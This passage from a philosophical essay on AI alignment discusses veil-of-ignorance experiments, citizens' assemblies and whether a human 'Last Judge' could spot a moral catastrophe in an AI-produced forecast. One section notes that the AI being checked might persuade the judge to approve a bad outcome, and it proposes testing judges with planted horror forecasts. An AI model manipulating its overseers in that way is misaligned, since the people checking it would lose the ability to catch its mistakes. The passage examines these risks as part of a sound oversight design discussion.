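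Imagining the veil made people more willing to save the larger number, because someone who might be any of the ten patients has a 90% chance of surviving if the hospital moves the oxygen and a 10% chance if it doesn't. It also made them more likely to give to an effective charity over a less effective one, and to favour self-driving cars that save as many lives as possible.

This is evidence that veils change people's minds, but much weaker evidence that they remove partiality. Participants who judged the hospital case without a veil weren't patients, so they had no personal interest to set aside. Some of them presumably thought that a doctor may not take oxygen from one person to help others. The veil made that objection less prominent by turning a question about what people may do to one another into a question about odds. A utilitarian would welcome the change, but a critic could call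 it a bias in the procedure.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that led to a different principle. In five studies, 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the members of a group. Some participants knew whether they were among the better-off or worse-off members, and others did not. Most of those who didn't know told the assistant to put the worst-off first, and they were more likely to do so than those who knew. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Neither their politics nor their attitudes to risk adequately explained the result.

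Unlike the people judging the hospital, these participants stood to gain or lose by their choice, so this is better evidence that a veil reduces self-interest. The two sets of experiments tested different questions, and their results don't contradict each other. But someone who wants AI to help the greatest number and someone who wants it to help the worst-off could each cite an experiment in which impartial people tended to favour their view. The way organisers describe the veil and the options may therefore influence what people decide.

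A veil of ignorance can even increase disagreement. A project at UniDistance, a Swiss university, studied people with different ideals of fairness, such as equality and efficiency. Some had to state their moral views behind a veil before choosing. This made their choices less selfish but more polarised, because people followed their opposing ideals more closely. Learning what their peers had chosen did not reduce the polarisation.

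Both effects can happen at once. Suppose two people each have £12, and any money they give to a stranger doubles. One believes in equality and thinks she should keep £8, so that the stranger gets £8 too. The other believes in efficiency and thinks he should give everything away. Normally, each goes a quarter of the way from keeping everything to doing what they think is right, so she keeps £11 and he keeps £9. After stating their moral views, they go three-quarters of the way, so she keeps £9 and he keeps £3. Both have become more generous, but the difference between the amounts they keep has grown from £2 to £6.

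Selfish people can often reach a compromise by dividing money, and they may have little else to disagree about. Once a veil makes them set their own interests aside, they may find that they disagree about what is right. If the people choosing a reflection procedure are already sincere and public-spirited, removing self-interest could leave them disagreeing as much as before, or more.

The main weakness of nearly all these experiments is that they hide a person's position, such as being rich, being the defendant or standing to lose €3, whereas a blind choice of reflection procedure hides a moral conclusion. A vegetarian who forgets whether she is rich will still want a procedure that ends with everyone giving up meat. Only Bol and colleagues measured moral opinions separately from self-interest, and the opinions kept their influence. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that blindness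 reduces greed, but little that it stops people from promoting their moral opinions. It may well do so when they can't tell which procedure favours those opinions, but testing that would require opinions people care about and outcomes they can't guess.

### A promise made before the result

The effect of blindness also has to last after everyone learns the outcome. Weidinger and McKee found some evidence that it can. In a later round, participants knew their position and had a selfish reason to change their minds. Those who had first chosen behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice than those who had known their position all along.

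In a game, though, people risk a little money and no reputation. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate involved a real promise. After the yellow vest protests, which began over fuel taxes, President Emmanuel Macron agreed to an assembly of 150 people chosen by lottery. The government asked them how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially just way. Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. He knew the goal, which his government had set, but not what the members would propose.

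In June 2020, the members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate submitted 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 and used three vetoes, which he called jokers, against a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways, a 4% tax on large dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. If he had stopped there, the vetoes would have worked much like the limited veto of a Last Judge, though the proposals he blocked would not have been catastrophic.

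But the government also retreated on other proposals. The members wanted to delay 5G mobile networks until someone had assessed their effects, but the government went ahead with them. They wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, and the 2021 law lowered that threshold to two and a half hours. A planned referendum on adding the climate to Article 1 of the constitution never took place because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. When the members met in early 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

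Partiality may not explain every retreat from Macron's promise. After he made it, the pandemic damaged the economy, particularly the airlines, and members of parliament had promised nothing. But Macron could still reject proposals after reading them, so making the promise before he knew what they were gave the convention's members little protection. A head of government who adopted a moral reflection procedure blind could keep the same power, and would be tempted to use it if the result required more than the lower speed limit Macron rejected.

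The losing side may turn against a procedure even when that side has no veto. In *‘You Can’t Always Get What You Want’*, Brummel (2020) studied how people's support for referendums changed after one took place. Support fell among the losers in nearly all cases, and there was very little evidence that it rose among the winners.

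## Whether today's judges would recognise a moral catastrophe

A judge who screens only for catastrophes has little reason to be partial, because few political parties support outcomes such as mass torture. But the screen is useful only if the judge can distinguish a moral horror from an improvement that merely looks horrible. Many people in the past would have failed that test, since they would have rejected reforms that nearly everyone now supports and they accepted atrocities as normal or even admirable.

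### What earlier judges would have vetoed

When Yudkowsky considers whether programmers should look at CEV's result before acting on it, he asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Others would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to accept a few white people's view that black people were people. Even most abolitionists would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there.

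He thinks our future is certain to contain something that would horrify us, however well things go, because moral progress will continue. Perhaps people will abandon private property, or everyone will have their mind uploaded to a computer whether they like it or not. If he is right, a judge could not tell a good future from a terrible one by horror alone, because both would horrify her. She would have to consider what kind of horror she felt, and how much.

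Yudkowsky was guessing about 1800, but pollsters have measured more recent opinion. According to Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021), only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958. The Supreme Court made these marriages legal nationwide in 1967, and a year later 20% approved. Approval didn't reach a majority until 1997, and rose to 94% by 2021.

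A judge picked at random in 1958 would almost certainly have disapproved of a future in which interracial marriages were ordinary, but she might still have allowed it. Gallup notes that Americans' answers in 1965 and 1968 seem to contradict each other because the earlier question asked whether interracial marriage should be a crime, while the later one asked only whether people approved of it. Someone can disapprove of a marriage without wanting it banned, and can want it banned without thinking it catastrophic. A judge asked whether a future is catastrophic should therefore raise fewer false alarms than one asked whether she approves of it.

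The choice of judges matters too. In 1968, 56% of non-white adults approved of interracial marriage, compared with 17% of white adults, so an all-white panel would have been much more likely to object to it. If a veto required a unanimous vote, a larger panel would be less likely to veto something by mistake. With approval at 4%, a random panel of twelve has a 39% chance of including someone who approves and could block a veto, and a panel of fifty has an 87% chance. But if 1% of people would welcome a hell for everybody else, as in Thomas Cederborg's example, the panel of fifty has a 39% chance of including someone who would block a veto of that outcome.

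The polls reveal a false alarm only if today's majority is right. Few people doubt that it is right about interracial marriage, but opinion doesn't always move in one direction. American support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026). A judge picked at random in 2022 would therefore have been slightly more likely to welcome a future with such marriages than one picked in 2026. If the two disagreed, we couldn't tell from the polls which one was mistaken.

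### A catastrophe nobody has noticed

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that we probably still have moral blind spots, as earlier generations did. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious, happens on a large scale, and involves many members of society. Almost every earlier society committed such wrongs, often while thinking well of itself. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. He expects the first generation that gets everything right to have parents who got nearly everything right, and our parents did not.

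He also argues that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95% sure that each of fifteen practices, such as our prisons or our neglect of the world's poor, is not catastrophically wrong. If these judgments are independent, the chance that all fifteen are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, so we are more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

This figure depends on how the possible mistakes are related. If no two of the claims could be false together, the chance that all fifteen are true would fall to 25%. Williams thinks some mistakes exclude each other, because a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. But if the claims were either all true or all false, the chance would be 95%. Moral mistakes may well cluster, since someone who ignores animals' suffering because it is convenient may ignore foreigners' suffering for the same reason.

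If Williams is right, a judge could make both kinds of error about the same wrong. She wouldn't be alarmed to see it continue in a forecast, because she grew up with it, but she might be alarmed to see it end, because ending it could be very expensive. Williams points out that Southerners were right that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. They were wrong to think this harm could outweigh the importance of ending slavery. Similarly, a forecast of a society that had become much poorer by ending a wrong would look bad to anyone who didn't recognise the wrong.

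In 1861, Congress tried to give its own generation a veto over later ones by passing the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and prevented any later amendment from changing this. Congress hoped to avert a civil war, but too few states ratified the amendment. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong. A Last Judge's veto is less dangerous if it stops only one procedure and leaves people free to try another.

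### When pity corrects a principle

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) explains why a judge should listen to some of her feelings, though these examples might suggest that she should ignore them. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy from Missouri who is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. His conscience troubles him because he thinks he is robbing Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting runaway slaves ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. All the arguments he knows are for betraying Jim. Only sympathy stops him, and he thinks he has been weak.

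Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, also felt sympathy, but he overcame it. He told SS generals that it was glorious that they had seen hundreds of corpses lying side by side and remained decent. He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor blamed on inner conflict. Bennett thinks Himmler's talk of duty and burdens expresses a morality, though a wicked one. Both Huck and Himmler would have done well to let their sympathies change their principles.

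Bennett thinks that seeing what a principle leads to can make it impossible to hold. The First World War turned the poet Wilfred Owen from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Owen wrote that nobody who had watched a man choke in a gas attack would tell children that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. A forecast could give a judge the same experience before anyone was harmed, but only if it was vivid. Bennett asks his readers to picture the Holocaust as families walking to what they think are bath-houses, because an abstract description would not have the same effect.

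Himmler's example also makes it harder to choose a judge. Yudkowsky wanted someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would presumably raise few false alarms about other people's marriages. But someone used to overcoming her revulsion might also overcome it if she saw a massacre.

Bennett doesn't trust sympathy completely either. A mother who can't bear her sick child's screams may keep the doctor away. He also thinks it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, and that a soldier shaken by the war's horrors should not have let them turn him into a pacifist.

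Pity is easier to check than disgust, because it is a response to someone's suffering. Organisers could require the judge to say who suffers in the forecast, and how. Someone disgusted by interracial marriage in 1958 would have found this difficult. She might have claimed that the couples' children would be miserable, but the forecast could show whether they were.

### Victims the judge doesn't count

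Requiring a judge to name a victim doesn't help if she pities the wrong people. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, describes parts of the novel that don't fit Bennett's account. Jim plans to buy his wife and children out of slavery, or to have an abolitionist steal them if their owner won't sell. Huck expresses no sympathy for the family but feels sorry for the owner, a stranger who has never harmed him.

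Later, Jim's captors lock him in a cabin. Huck could free him easily, but his friend Tom Sawyer wants an escape like the ones in adventure stories, so they leave Jim there for three weeks. They fill the cabin with rats that bite him and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food. It badly damages his teeth, and Huck is delighted with how well it worked.

Clarke argues that Huck's principles have shaped his sympathies, so his sympathies can't reliably correct his principles. Huck notices that Jim misses his family as much as a white man would. But when Jim gives up his chance of escape to help Tom, who has been shot, Huck decides that Jim must be "white inside". He can then admire Jim without doubting that slavery is right for other black people. A judge who watched one appealing victim in a forecast might also make an exception for that person and still approve of how the other victims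 are treated.

Huck is fictional, but Clarke also cites work in moral psychology by Paul Bloom, Jesse Prinz and others on how strongly prejudice shapes ordinary empathy. Philosophers have debated whether Huck deserves praise for protecting Jim when he believed it was wrong, and *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Bennett's view that he does. For a screen, how often such feelings are right matters more than whether people deserve praise for acting on them.

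Clarke puts more trust in conscious moral reasoning, but reasoning can also lead to monstrous conclusions. Bennett describes the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who argued that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. Edwards held that any crime against God is infinitely bad because God is infinitely excellent. He concluded that sinners deserve eternal torment, and he expected people in heaven to enjoy watching it.

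A screen could test outcomes against both pity and principle, and stop a procedure if its outcome failed either test. Suppose each test misses 40% of catastrophes and wrongly rejects 20% of acceptable outcomes. If their errors were independent, the combined screen would miss only 16% of catastrophes but reject 36% of acceptable outcomes. The two error rates would add up to 52% instead of 60%, a modest improvement. But if Clarke is right that principles shape sympathies, judges would often overlook the same victims on both tests, and the improvement could disappear.

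All humans may share some biases. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider how evolution might have shaped the values that people would give an AI. If humans are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were available to our ancestors, this would undermine a decision to leave those minds' preferences out of a reflection procedure. By the same reasoning, a judge who felt nothing when she saw digital minds in torment couldn't treat her calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Drawing a panel from every religion and party wouldn't help much if all its members had the same bias.

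Williams uses pigs to show how serious a mistake about who counts morally could be. Americans slaughter about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, the slaughter is as bad as killing a million people every year.

Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In a simple version, three copies of GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. Testers would show them invented evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The three would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person doesn't exist. One vote against would be enough to save the person.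 AIs like these might notice victims that a human panel overlooked, but they could have picked up human biases from the writing they learned from.

People could also overcorrect for evolution's influence on their moral views. Dale and Saad call arguments for such corrections extremely controversial. They warn that an AI might learn to reject favouritism towards one's own species and go on to reject the special importance of friends and family. They would rather an AI changed its values too little than too much, because a bad change in a powerful AI could be catastrophic.

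### Outcomes that are too strange or too well presented

A judge may also fail to recognise a catastrophe because she can't understand what she is looking at. In one thought experiment, a man's mind has grown until his brain is the size of a galaxy. He shows his former self the world he now considers ideal, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny machines. He says the patterns are a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. His former self can see the appeal of the puppies but not of the lights, and can't tell whether the larger mind has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

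Yudkowsky sorts a person's extrapolated wishes by "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain them to that person today. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At a long distance, they could not understand it at all. Yudkowsky can imagine handing the world over to a will he doesn't understand, but he would want to understand the reason for doing so.

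A judge who has only an afternoon to decide will probably do worst with outcomes that are moderately far from her current moral views, because she would come to accept some of them after years of study. The organisers could give her those years, but the only teacher capable of helping her might be the AI whose work she is checking.

The same AI might also talk her into accepting a bad outcome. Organisers could test for this by mixing forecasts of known horrors with the real forecast and having the AI present each as favourably as it could. If the judges approved eight of twenty planted horrors, their approval of the real outcome would be weak evidence that it was good. But the organisers could plant only horrors they recognised themselves. Slaveholders designing this test for other slaveholders would not have included slavery among the horrors.

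Giving the judge facts without the AI's arguments would help, but whoever selects the facts can still mislead her. According to Clarke, propaganda in Huck's Missouri depicted abolitionists as fools, or as frauds who encouraged slaves to run away so that others could exploit them. A forecast could support that picture without any false statements by describing only the abolitionists who really were frauds.

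### Testing a short list on the past

A judge would rely less on her feelings if she had a short list of forbidden outcomes. She would only have to say whether an outcome involves mass killing, torture or human extinction, not whether she approves of it. The table applies these questions to three reforms and three atrocities, as if each had been forecast as an outcome.

| Forecast | How some contemporaries saw it | Result of the short list |
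|---|---|---|
| Abolition of American slavery | White Southerners feared for their economy and way of life | Pass, unless the list covers the Civil War |
| Legal interracial marriage, judged in 1958 | Only 4% of Americans approved of such marriages | Pass |
| Legal same-sex marriage, judged in 1996 | Only 27% of Americans supported it | Pass |
| American slavery | White people in the slave states generally accepted it | Pass, unless the judge counts whipping as torture |
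| Torture of heretics | Church officials thought it was right, though it probably distressed some of them | Stop |
| Nazi murder of the Jews | Himmler called it a heavy burden that he had to bear | Stop |

A judge who relied on the opinions in the middle column could have been wrong all six times. The list is clearly right about four of the six, so here it reduces both false alarms and misses. But six hand-picked cases can't establish an error rate, and people today can write the list with all six in mind. A list written by churchmen in 1500 might have included the spread of heresy and would probably have left out torture, though Williams counts the routine torture of criminals, witnesses and prisoners of war among the typical wrongs of earlier societies.

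Whether the list would have ruled out abolition depends on whether it covers how an outcome comes about. The American Civil War killed hundreds of thousands of people, so a full and accurate forecast in 1800 would have included mass killing. Williams thinks ending slavery was worth a war. If the list ignored deaths on the way to an outcome, abolition would have passed, but so would a procedure whose supporters exterminated their opponents and then lived in peace.

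The list could make an exception for justified killing, as Estlund's does for justified wars, but the judge would then have to decide what was justified. Williams gives the example of an anti-Semite who believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. As a judge, he could accept the Holocaust as self-defence. Counting all deaths, justified or not, would prevent this, but it would also rule out some wars that most people think were right.

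Slavery would be easy to add to the list today, but it would have been among the most disputed items in America in 1800. A short list can therefore prevent many false alarms and stop a judge from excusing a massacre, while doing little for victims whose interests hardly anyone considers.

Even extinction can be hard to identify. If everyone had uploaded their minds to computers and their bodies had died, one judge might think everyone had survived and another that everyone was dead. Better forecasting wouldn't resolve this, because the judges would agree about what had happened but disagree about what a person is.

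Judges might find it easier to recognise an outcome that nobody could correct. Dale and Saad compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can eventually overcome most mistakes but must not adopt goals that would destroy their whole future. A judge who looked only for permanent mistakes would probably have accepted the two marriage reforms and rejected the Corwin Amendment. But she would also have accepted slavery without the amendment, because the country could still abolish it, even though abolition would not have helped people who had already died enslaved.

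A judge today would also raise some false alarms. Yudkowsky hopes CEV would produce a bill of rights, which might bind people forever, even if they later changed their minds. A judge who rejected anything permanent would have to veto a permanent ban on torture.
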